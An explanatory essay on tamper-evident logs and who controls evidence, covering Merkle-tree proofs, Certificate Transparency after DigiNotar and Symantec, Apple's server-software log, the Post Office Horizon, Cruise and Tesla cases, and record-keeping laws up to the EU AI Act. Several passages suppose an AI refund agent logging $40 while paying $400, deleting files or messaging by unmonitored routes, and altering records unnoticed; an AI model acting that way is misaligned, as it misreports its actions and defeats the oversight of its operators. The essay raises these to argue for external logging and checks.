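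A *consistency proof* shows that the owner has only added to the log since an earlier date. Suppose the auditor saved the tree head when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. The owner supplies three hashes, for entries 1 to 4, 5 to 6, and 7 to 8. The auditor combines the hashes for 1 to 4 and 5 to 6, which should give the old tree head. The auditor then combines the hashes for 5 to 6 and 7 to 8, and joins the result to the hash for 1 to 4, which should give the new tree head. If the owner has changed entry 5, the hash for entries 5 to 6 is different, and no single value can pass both tests.

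Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when separate hardware did the signing. They also found a way to delete old entries under an agreed rule, for example after a fixed number of years, and prove that nothing else was deleted. This could help an operator that must keep some records and erase others.

### Different versions for different people

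The proofs reveal changes only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that an owner can change an entry without being caught if they know nobody will check it. The auditor also needs an old tree head to compare with the new one. Otherwise, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, the owner could alter a record, recalculate the whole tree, and present the result as the original.

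An auditor cannot detect changes to entries added after the last tree head it received. If that tree head covers six entries, the owner can replace entries 7 and 8, and the new log will still be consistent with the first six. The owner can do this until the next tree head leaves its control, which may take up to a week if tree heads are published weekly, like the ones in the New York Times.

The owner can also keep two logs. In one, entry 7 records a refund without approval, and in the other it records the same refund with a manager's approval. The owner always shows the first log to the payments team and the second to the auditor. Both logs pass every consistency proof because entries are only ever added to them, so neither reader notices anything wrong. But if the two readers compare tree heads for the same log length, they find different hashes, both signed by the owner, which the owner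 cannot easily explain as an accident.

Crosby and Wallach therefore require auditors to exchange tree heads, or the owner to publish them where everyone sees the same ones. Schneier and Kelsey had similarly suggested that machines record each other's latest links in their own logs. Witnesses do this comparison routinely. Each keeps the last tree head it approved and signs a new one only after receiving a consistency proof between the two. Readers then reject any tree head without enough witness signatures.

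Suppose a log has five witnesses and readers require signatures from three of them. To show people two conflicting versions of the log, the owner would need three signatures on each, or six in total. With only five witnesses, at least one would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. This works only if the witnesses are independent, since five subsidiaries of the owner would be no better than one.

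### DigiNotar and the missing count

The largest test of these methods has been on the web. When a browser opens a bank's website, it must verify that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank and not to someone intercepting the connection. A certificate authority, usually a company, checks who controls the site and signs a certificate linking the site's name to its key. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and in 2011 almost any of them could sign a certificate for almost any site.

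In the summer of 2011 an intruder took over DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Investigators from the security firm Fox-IT found traces of the attack from June 17, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. The intruder issued the first false certificate on July 10. One certificate, for Google, allowed someone to intercept the traffic of Google users in Iran, and iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt* reports 298,140 affected internet addresses. DigiNotar did not promptly tell its customers or the government, according to *Operation Black Tulip* by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The false Google certificate came to light in late August, when Google's Chrome browser warned a user in Iran. Chrome had a built-in list of the certificate authorities entitled to vouch for Google's sites, a protection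 that most other sites did not have.

Fox-IT found 531 false certificates, but this was not a complete count. The intruder controlled all of DigiNotar's certificate servers and could therefore alter the log files kept on them, according to Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*. Nobody could establish how many other false certificates existed, so browser makers could not block only the false ones. They rejected every certificate DigiNotar had issued, including those of its legitimate customers, according to CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)*. The company went bankrupt in September.

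### Public logs for certificates

Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers began to design that year, keeps the record of certificates outside the authority that issues them. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe the revised 2021 design in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*. An authority sends each new certificate to one or more public logs, which use Merkle trees. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, and the website sends the timestamp to the browser with the certificate. Anyone can read the logs, so a bank can look for certificates in its name that it never requested and ask the authority to revoke them.

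The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and an attacker can use one until someone checking the logs notices it. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log could show different versions to different people, and leave the solution to other work. Chrome reduces this risk by requiring timestamps from at least two logs run by different operators. Engineers are also working on certificates that would carry the signatures of outside witnesses.

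The designers planned for browsers to eventually refuse any certificate without proof of logging. Chrome began requiring this proof in January 2015 for *extended validation* certificates, which involve stricter identity checks, and extended the rule to all public certificates issued after April 30, 2018. Apple followed in October 2018, and Mozilla's desktop Firefox in February 2025. The browsers exempt private authorities, such as one that a company installs on its own computers.

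### What outsiders found at Symantec

Symantec was one of the world's largest certificate authorities. On September 14, 2015, its subsidiary Thawte created an extended validation certificate for google.com, in the preliminary form that authorities send to the logs before final issue. Google, which had not requested the certificate, found it in the public logs. Symantec said its staff had made the certificate for an internal test, and it dismissed several employees.

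Symantec then audited its records and reported in early October that it had issued 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the site owners, who included Google and the browser maker Opera. Google searched the public logs and said it found several more doubtful certificates within a few minutes. After Google shared these with other browser makers, Symantec searched again and reported another 164 certificates, covering 76 domain names, and 2,458 for names that nobody had registered. Outsiders had found only a handful of these, but that was enough to show that the first audit was incomplete.

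Most certificates did not yet have to be logged, so outsiders could not tell whether the second count was complete either. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every new certificate from June 1, 2016, almost two years before it required the same of other certificate authorities.

In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who ran an independent monitoring service, found more unauthorised Symantec certificates in the logs, including some for example.com. Many of them came from a South Korean partner that checked applications on Symantec's behalf. Symantec at first identified 127 faulty certificates. In March Google said that Symantec's answers to its questions had raised the number to at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec called this exaggerated and maintained that 127 was correct. Google's figure was higher because it included all certificates that depended on partners whose checks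 Google considered unreliable, even if the certificates turned out to be accurate. The larger figure came from the investigation that followed Ayer's discovery, not directly from the logs.

Google removed Chrome's trust in Symantec's old certificates in two stages. In April 2018 it rejected those issued before June 2016, when compulsory logging began, and in October 2018 it rejected the rest. Mozilla adopted a similar plan. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and about 30% of DigiCert.

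The case is good evidence that a public log can expose an incomplete internal audit. The result also depended heavily on Google, which ran some of the logs, employed people to read them, and controlled the browser that most people used. Ayer could find bad certificates without special access, but he could not make Symantec stop issuing them.

### Why refusing unlogged items makes a log complete

A hash chain or Merkle tree can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. This limit applies to new designs for AI, as it did to DigiNotar's files. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), which combines chains and trees to log the actions of AI agents, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

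Certificate Transparency logs are nearly complete because a certificate is useless until a browser accepts it, and browsers that enforce Certificate Transparency refuse unlogged certificates. An attacker who obtains a false certificate for a bank must log it, where the bank can see it, before it will work in those browsers. The logs should therefore contain every certificate that works in those browsers, though not every certificate ever signed. This would have helped in the DigiNotar case, because investigators could have counted the usable false certificates without relying on DigiNotar's servers.

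A dishonest log operator could still sign a timestamp for a certificate and then leave the certificate out of the log. But anyone who has the timestamp can use it as evidence against the operator by demanding an inclusion proof, which the operator will be unable to give.

The log entry is the certificate itself, so it can't misdescribe what the authority signed, whereas a harness can log a $400 refund as $40.

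Something similar could work for the shop's refunds. The payment company could refuse to pay any refund unless the instruction came with a signed timestamp from an outside log. The agent could not then pay $400 in secret, because an unlogged instruction would fail. It also could not log $40 and pay $400, as long as the payment company checked that the timestamp matched the instruction it received. The payment company would have to be independent of the shop, and refuse unlogged refunds even when the log was out of service and customers were waiting.

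Many actions don't need anybody else's acceptance. An agent can delete a file on a computer it controls, or send a message by a route that nobody monitors, whether or not the action is logged. To get the same protection, the operator would have to put a gatekeeper in front of the file or the network and keep the agent from bypassing it.

### Apple's log of AI server software

Apple has applied the rule to the software on its AI servers. Its phones and computers handle many AI requests themselves, but send the more demanding ones to Private Cloud Compute, a system Apple announced in June 2024. A user who sends private messages to a server normally has to trust what the company says the server does with them. Apple wanted the user's device to be able to check which software would receive the request.

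Apple keeps a public, append-only log containing a hash of every software version it runs on these servers. When a server starts, its security hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result. Before sending a request, the user's device checks this signed measurement against the log, then encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged version can read it. If Apple put an unlogged version on a server, users' devices would not send it any requests, just as a browser rejects an unlogged certificate.

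The log contains hashes, which cannot show whether a version is safe, so Apple also publishes the software for outsiders to inspect. In October 2024 it released a tool that lets researchers run the server software on a Mac, along with the source code for some of the components, and offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Researchers have to examine the rest without the source code, which is slower. Apple also designs the chips and runs the log, so users must trust its hardware to measure the software correctly.

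In January 2026, Apple said that its next AI models would be based on Google's Gemini. Apple and Google said in a joint statement that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute.

To protect privacy, Apple designed the servers to delete each request after answering it, and its own staff cannot see the request. This leaves a large gap for anyone investigating a failure. If a model gave someone dangerous advice, the public log would help establish which software versions were in use, but Apple would have no record of the question or the answer. Any evidence of the exchange would be with the user, who can export a report of the requests their device sent during the previous seven days.

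## Cases in which the operator controlled the evidence

Few organisations publish their logs or let an outside party hold a copy, so someone harmed by a company's system usually has to ask that company for the evidence. The British Post Office, the robotaxi company Cruise and the carmaker Tesla all had detailed records of what their systems had done, and for a time each controlled how much of those records courts, regulators or injured people could see.

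### Missing money at the Post Office

Subpostmasters, who are self-employed, run most British post offices. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, a till and accounting system from ICL, which Fujitsu owned. Subpostmasters regularly counted their cash and stock and compared the total with Horizon's figure. If Horizon's figure was higher, the Post Office treated the difference as the subpostmaster's debt, and in many cases as evidence of theft or false accounting.

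In England and Wales the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself. It was also the alleged victim and the investigator, and it decided which computer records to request. About 1,000 people faced prosecution and only 50 to 60 avoided conviction, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*, which summarises the first report of the public inquiry. Some 236 people went to prison.

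Fujitsu stored Horizon's record of each branch in a central archive, the audit store, which held every transaction and every key that the subpostmaster or an assistant had pressed. The judge in the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019) called this audit data complete and accurate. Subpostmasters could not search it. Their own terminals showed about six weeks of transactions, later two months, so an accountant looking for the cause of an older shortfall needed the archive.

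Only the Post Office could ask Fujitsu for the data. Their contract covered a fixed number of requests a year, and Fujitsu charged for more, which may be one reason the Post Office asked so rarely. The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, observed that cost does not excuse a failure to obtain or disclose important evidence. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, and in many of these cases it noted that nothing showed the Post Office had obtained the audit data for the prosecution. Those prosecutions had relied on Horizon's totals without the entries that could have confirmed or disproved them.

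Even the audit data could mislead someone who saw only an extract. In 2012 a customer at the Lepton branch in Yorkshire paid a telephone bill of £76.09. The connection failed during the transaction, and Horizon automatically reversed the payment. The subpostmaster denied reversing it. Helen Rose, a Post Office investigator, looked into the case in 2013 and found that the standard extract did not make clear whether a person or the system had reversed the payment. She knew what to look for only because a Fujitsu engineer had explained it to her. A court with the same extract could easily have concluded that the subpostmaster was lying.

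### Fujitsu's access and its list of errors

The Post Office maintained for years that nobody outside a branch could change its transactions. It told the BBC so in 2015, when Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, said on television that he and his colleagues had routinely changed them. Some people at the Post Office had reason to know the claim was false, because its auditor, Ernst & Young, had warned in 2011 that too many Fujitsu staff had powerful access to the system, and in 2014 the consultancy Deloitte had described a way of inserting transactions.

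When 555 claimants sued the Post Office, it again denied that Fujitsu could alter branch data remotely, but it withdrew the denial as Fujitsu's witnesses corrected their statements. Mr Justice Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the original version of Horizon, they could also insert a transaction that appeared to come from the branch. The audit store would then hold an unaltered record of the transaction under the wrong person's name, and that record would support a false accusation.

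Until July 2015, Fujitsu's logs for staff with the most powerful access recorded when they logged on and off, but not what they did in between. A fuller log might have settled who did what, but nobody can now reconstruct all the changes those staff made.

Fujitsu also kept a *known error log*, a database of faults and workarounds written by support staff. It was the obvious place to look for an innocent explanation of a shortfall, but subpostmasters did not know it existed. When the claimants' lawyers asked for it, the Post Office at first would not confirm that it existed, then argued that it was irrelevant, and later that it belonged to Fujitsu and was outside the Post Office's control. The court eventually obtained thousands of entries. Using these and other support records, the two sides' experts agreed that there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs that had caused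 lasting errors in branch accounts. The High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6)* (2019) examines them one by one.

The Post Office and Fujitsu knew about one of these bugs at the time. In 2010 a new version of Horizon sometimes dropped a discrepancy from a branch's accounts while the Post Office's central accounts still showed it. The bug affected about 60 branches. Staff from both companies noticed that the two figures disagreed and met to discuss what to do. They wrote in their notes that news of the bug could damage branches' confidence in Horizon and affect court cases in which subpostmasters disputed its data. One option was to correct the branch's figure remotely, but they wrote that this could raise questions of tampering.

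That October a jury convicted Seema Misra, who had run a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £75,000. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for Horizon records, but the Post Office had supplied audit data for only part of the period. Days before the trial, a member of staff emailed a description of the new bug to the Post Office's criminal lawyers, who did not disclose it to the defence. The bug can't have caused Misra's shortfall, because it arose in a version of Horizon that her branch had not used. But the prosecution asked the jury to trust Horizon, and the defence could have used the bug to show that Horizon could produce wrong balances and that the Post Office knew it. Misra went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal cleared her in 2021.

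In 2013 the Post Office began something like a contradiction queue. On the advice of Simon Clarke, an outside barrister, it held a weekly call at which departments reported problems with Horizon, so that prosecutors would know what they had to disclose. A few weeks later Clarke wrote that he had heard of an instruction to shred the minutes, and advised that doing so could amount to perverting the course of justice. The call had no outside member and nobody outside the Post Office kept the minutes, so its value as a safeguard depended on people whose past cases could be undermined by what was reported.

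### What the court found

Fraser gave judgment on December 16, 2019. He found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. He considered the original system, in use until 2010, "not remotely robust". He found that its successor was better but did not justify the Post Office's confidence in it, and that only the version introduced in 2017 was reasonably sound. He compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat. He sent papers to the Director of Public Prosecutions because he doubted the truth of evidence that Fujitsu employees had given in earlier cases.

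The claimants had settled a few days before for £58 million, most of which went on legal fees. They succeeded where individual defendants had failed largely because there were 555 of them and they had a commercial funder, so they could pay for experts and a long dispute over disclosure. Roll's testimony also helped, because their lawyers learned from it what to ask for.

The scandal might have ended much sooner if the Post Office had been required to hand over the keystrokes and the matching error log entries whenever a subpostmaster disputed a shortfall. An accountant could then have compared a few transactions with the cash. This would not have explained every shortfall, because changes by Fujitsu's staff left so little record, but it would have shown investigators early on that different branches had the same fault.

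### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this requirement impractical as computers became more common, and Parliament passed its repeal in 1999. The older common-law presumption that machines work correctly then applied to computers as well.

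A defendant can rebut the presumption that a computer was working correctly, but needs some evidence of a fault. In the Horizon cases, that evidence was in the known error log and the audit store, and the Post Office, as prosecutor, controlled access to both. It could truthfully tell a court that the defendant had no evidence of a fault, because it had not disclosed any.

The presumption was probably only part of the cause. Fujitsu's standard witness statements still included a sentence, in the style of section 69, saying that the computer had been operating properly. If Parliament had kept the section, prosecutors could have used the same sentence to satisfy it, and a court without access to the error log would have had little reason to doubt that claim. The UK government also put much of the blame on failures to examine and disclose evidence when it announced a review in January 2025.

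That review, the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), asked lawyers, police and others over twelve weeks whether to change the presumption. No legislation followed. In February 2026 the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Ministers worried mainly that computers now produce so much ordinary evidence, from phone records to breath tests, that proving its reliability each time would slow every trial.

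Chakrabarti's second version, in March, answered part of this objection. It would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, so courts would need proof of reliability only in a real dispute. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and their courts still function. He also expected the minister to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases. According to Parallel Parliament, Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on that understanding, and the presumption stayed in place. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, suspected that the government had shelved the subject as too difficult.

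Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, asked in the same debate how people could contest a computer's output without access to the system that produced it. A new presumption or procedural rule won't help defendants much unless it solves this problem. Kidron also mentioned false statements by AI systems, which are harder to contest. A subpostmaster with a good accountant could have checked Horizon's sums, but an outsider usually can't work out why a language model gave a particular answer, even with the full transcript.

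### Convictions, compensation and the inquiry

In 2024, Parliament took the unusual step of overturning convictions by statute. The law had overturned 611 convictions, in addition to those the courts had already quashed, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026). By January 31, 2026, claimants had received about £1.44 billion under three compensation schemes, but 2,434 people were still waiting for full payment. Fujitsu had acknowledged a moral obligation to contribute but had paid nothing.

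The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published its first volume in July 2025. The volume deals mainly with compensation and the harm to subpostmasters, including 13 suicides. Williams also concluded that Fujitsu employees knew of the bugs and that Post Office officials should have known the system was faulty, yet both organisations "maintained a fiction" that its data was accurate. The government tracks its response to the inquiry on a public dashboard, last updated on October 13 (Cabinet Office, *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry*, 2026).

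Criminal liability will take longer to establish. Detectives have eight million documents and, by the spring of 2026, had questioned 13 of their 53 people of interest under caution, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. They aim to send files to prosecutors in early 2028, but say this could slip by up to five years without more staff.

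The same argument has begun over Capture, a program that some branches used before Horizon. It ran from floppy disks, and the Post Office at first said it had no information about it. In the March Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Beamish said the Post Office had opposed the appeal in the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal. The subpostmaster in that case has died, and her elderly widower is waiting for the result. Horizon claimants could at least obtain an archive, whereas campaigners had to piece together Capture's history from people who remembered it.

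### Twenty feet in San Francisco

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, withheld evidence for about ten days, compared with two decades for the Post Office, and faced consequences much sooner.

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and failed to detect that she was underneath. The car pulled toward the kerb, as it was programmed to do after such a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

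The car's cameras and sensors recorded all this, and Cruise held the recordings. Its staff had seen the dragging on video by early the next morning. More than 100 employees knew of it before the company met regulators that day, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate its own conduct. Yet Cruise described the first collision and left out the dragging in its statements to the press and its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency.

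Cruise and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) disagree about how much video Cruise showed at their October 3 meeting. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It obtained the complete footage on October 13. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel's January 2024 report offers an explanation that fits parts of both accounts. Cruise's staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and did not mention the dragging aloud. A poor internet connection interrupted playback in some of the meetings with officials, who may not have seen the end clearly.

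| Authority | Date | Outcome for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of its driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and closer reporting duties |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

In its agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. This goes further than the findings of Quinn Emanuel, which blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators but did not find that staff had set out to deceive the regulators. The admission carries more weight because Cruise made it against its own interest, while the law firm was working for Cruise. But it concerns the written report and does not settle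 what officials saw at the meetings.

Losing the permits mattered more to Cruise than the fines, which were small for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road across the country within days, its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

If the company had been required to send regulators the complete video and sensor data, they would have learned of the dragging within a day. Written reports let the company choose what to describe, and after a meeting officials have only their memory of what they saw. Any of those 100 employees could also have told a regulator, but none is known to have done so before the DMV found out.

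### The file on Tesla's server

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, when he bent down to find a dropped phone. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

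Within about three minutes, the car packed its crash data, including video and sensor readings, into a single file and sent it to Tesla. When Tesla's server confirmed receipt, the car deleted its own copy. Tesla then had the only copy that anyone could open by ordinary means.

A Florida police investigator asked Tesla for the data and took the car's Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre, where a technician said that the files were corrupted. In the lawsuit that followed, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find the crash file. But the contents of a deleted file normally remain in storage until something overwrites them. The plaintiffs' experts made an exact copy of the computer's memory chips and brought in a hacker who knew Tesla's software well. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the hacker recovered the data, along with traces of the upload. Tesla then found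 the file on its own servers.

The recovered data showed that the car had detected the parked Chevrolet and a pedestrian near it. At the trial, Tesla's lawyers called the company's handling of the evidence clumsy but denied any intention to hide it. They said Tesla had not believed it had the file. A large company with badly indexed storage could make that mistake, but the plaintiffs pointed out that the upload was automatic and that Tesla's own engineers had designed it. Whether Tesla hid the file or did not know it had it, the family would not have had the data if the police had not kept the computer or if other data had overwritten the file.

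In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash involving Autopilot. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The jury was deciding whether Autopilot was defective and whether Tesla had warned drivers properly, so the verdict is not a finding that Tesla concealed evidence.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states support Tesla and want the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would remove about $70 million, the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026) reported. The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had enough evidence of defects and of misleading claims about Autopilot, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M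 Crash Verdict* (2026). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to overturn the verdict, blaming the driver's recklessness, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

A signed receipt from Tesla's server, containing a hash of the file and stored in the car, could have prevented the dispute over whether the file existed. If the owner or the police had been able to read the receipt, they would have known in 2019 what to ask for and could have checked that the file they got was the one the car had sent.

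### Recorders for automated cars

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, requires a recorder in cars that can drive themselves on motorways while the driver does something else. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan apply it, but the United States does not. The regulation would not have covered the Cruise or Tesla crash even in places that apply it, because Cruise's cars drove themselves on city streets and Tesla's Autopilot requires the driver to keep watching the road.

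The recorder, called a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, is meant mainly to establish whether the person or the system was driving. It makes an entry when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a serious failure. Each entry gives the event, its reason where relevant, and the date and time to within a second. The recorder must also let investigators identify the software version in use. When its memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. The regulation suggests room for 2,500 entries, or about six months of driving.

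These entries are small because they omit most of what happened. The recorder stores no video and no list of the objects the car detected. In a crash like Cruise's, it could have shown a collision followed by a manoeuvre to the roadside, which would have prompted questions, but it could not have shown that a woman was under the car. Other rules require a separate event data recorder, which covers speed and braking in the seconds around a crash.

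Regulation 157 removes most of the technical barriers to access. It requires that the entries survive a standard crash test, be protected against tampering and deletion, and be readable through a standard port, and that the manufacturer explain how to read them. An investigator who has the car should therefore be able to read the entries without relying on a hacker or the manufacturer's goodwill.

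It leaves national and regional law to decide who may read the data. In Germany, for example, the Road Traffic Act requires highly automated cars to record the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system. Traffic authorities can ask for this data, and the car's registered keeper must arrange for other people to receive it if they need it for a legal claim arising from an accident. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. These rights cover only the handover records, so a claimant who wanted the video that a car had sent to its manufacturer would still have to get it from the manufacturer, if necessary through a court.

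## Record-keeping laws, from stockbrokers to AI

Cruise and Tesla could largely decide how to store the evidence of a crash. Stockbrokers, auditors and drug makers have less freedom, because older laws specify which records they must keep, for how long, and sometimes in what form. AI laws also require record-keeping, but in much less detail.

### Storage that nobody can rewrite

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires stockbrokers to keep records of their trades and business messages for years. When the SEC (1997) first let them use optical disks, it required a format that nobody could rewrite or erase (WORM, or "write once, read many"). In 2003 it also accepted systems that locked records through a combination of hardware and software, and in 2019 it accepted software alone. By then the term "non-rewriteable", which originally described a physical disk, could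 also describe a record that software prevented anyone from changing.

Many firms ended up with two sets of records. Those in their working systems changed with every trade, while the WORM system held snapshots that firms kept only for compliance. According to the SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), SEC examiners usually took records from the working system because it was easier to search. They asked for the WORM copy when they suspected that someone had altered a record.

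Brokers complained that they were paying for an expensive archive that hardly anyone opened. Since May 2023 they have therefore had a choice. They can keep using WORM storage, or they can use a working system with an audit trail that includes:

- every change to a record and every deletion
- the date and time of each action that created, changed or deleted it
- the identity of the person responsible, if there was one
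- anything else needed to show that the record is authentic and to recreate the original.

Suppose a clerk changes a trade from 1,000 shares to 100. WORM storage keeps the original 1,000 in the locked copy. With an audit trail, the working system displays 100, but the firm must be able to produce the original record and show who changed it and when.

Trade associations wanted a looser rule, like one the US commodities regulator had adopted, that required only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted a result that examiners could test. They can check whether a firm is able to produce the original record, but whether its controls were appropriate is open to dispute.

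The rule has gaps that would matter if an AI agent did the clerk's job. It covers final records, such as the list of a day's trades, but not the changing figures the firm compiles them from. Much of what an investigator would want from an agent, such as its instructions and intermediate steps, is more like those working figures. The rule also expressly requires the identity of individuals but not of programs, though the last item on its list might cover programs. After a commenter pointed out that software often makes the changes, the SEC clarified that the trail must include the time of automated actions.

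The 2022 changes also ended the requirement that an outsider have access to the records. Previously, brokers with electronic records had to hire a third party that could download them, wherever they were stored, and that promised to help regulators do so. A broker can now name one of its own executives instead. According to FINRA (2022), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, a broker also no longer has to vouch to its supervisor that its system meets the rule's conditions. Loosening these requirements is less risky for brokers than for most companies because the other party to a trade usually has a record of it too, while an AI agent's actions often have no second record.

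### The crime of destroying records

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. That autumn, as the SEC began to ask questions, staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had destroyed large numbers of Enron documents. Prosecutors had no law that fitted this well. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Field Guidance on New Criminal Authorities* (2002) noted that one statute applied to people who persuaded others to destroy evidence but missed the "individual shredder". Another applied only if an official proceeding was already under way. A jury convicted Andersen under the first statute in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions had not properly required proof that Andersen knew it was doing wrong, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its business.

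Congress closed the gap with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Anyone who knowingly alters, destroys, conceals or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation can now go to prison for up to 20 years, even if the investigation has not begun. The law also requires auditors of listed companies to keep their working papers for five years.

The offence covers any record, so it already applies to AI logs. An engineer who edited an agent's log to mislead a federal safety agency could face prosecution. But a prosecutor has to prove intent, and a company that routinely deletes logs after 30 days normally has none. The law would also be hard to apply if an agent altered a record without anyone's knowledge, because no person would have intended the change. The threat of prison deters people only if they think someone might notice the change, so how logs are stored matters as well as the penalty.

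### Reading the audit trail before releasing a medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had its own rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, since 1997. It requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record when someone creates, changes or deletes a record, and a change must not obscure the earlier entry. Companies must keep the trail for at least as long as the record and let the FDA inspect and copy it. In 2003 the FDA said it would generally not enforce the audit-trail requirement while it reconsidered the rule, but the record-keeping duties in its other drug regulations still applied.

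The FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity also recommends that whoever reviews a drug maker's record check the changes to its critical data in the audit trail before giving final approval. It compares this to looking at the crossings-out on a paper form. Suppose a batch of tablets must contain at least 90% of the stated dose. The batch fails two tests, the first at 88%, then passes a third at 91%, and the laboratory analyst reports only the third. A reviewer who reads just the report would miss the two failures, which appear only in the audit trail.

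This practice addresses a weakness of the SEC's rule, which lets a firm keep a perfect trail that nobody opens until there is a scandal. The reviewer still works for the drug company and may want the batch to pass. But a manager who wanted to hide the failed tests would need the reviewer's cooperation, and the reviewer's signature would show who approved the result.

### What the EU AI Act requires

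The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging for *high-risk* AI systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and AI safety components in products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A shop's refund agent would not normally count as high-risk, so these rules would not require the shop in the earlier example to log the $400.

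The EU AI Act divides responsibilities between a *provider*, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a *deployer*, or operator, which uses it. A company that builds a system for its own use is both. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.

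Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out what to record. The appliedAI Institute, a German research body, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on this.

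*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors fall short of what Article 12 requires when people and AI systems work together. Many failures arise in the handover between them. For example, if a recruiter approves 300 automated rejections in ten minutes, a log of outputs may show 300 human-approved decisions. An investigator would also need to know what the recruiter saw and how long each decision took.

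The EU AI Act's *Article 19* requires providers to keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page describes the same minimum for deployers. Each must keep only the logs under its own control, and data-protection law can change the period. Six months is short compared with the five years for audit papers. A rejected job applicant may take more than six months to learn that other applicants had the same experience, and by then the employer may have lawfully deleted the logs. A regulator could argue that recruitment calls for a longer period, but the Act does not specify one.

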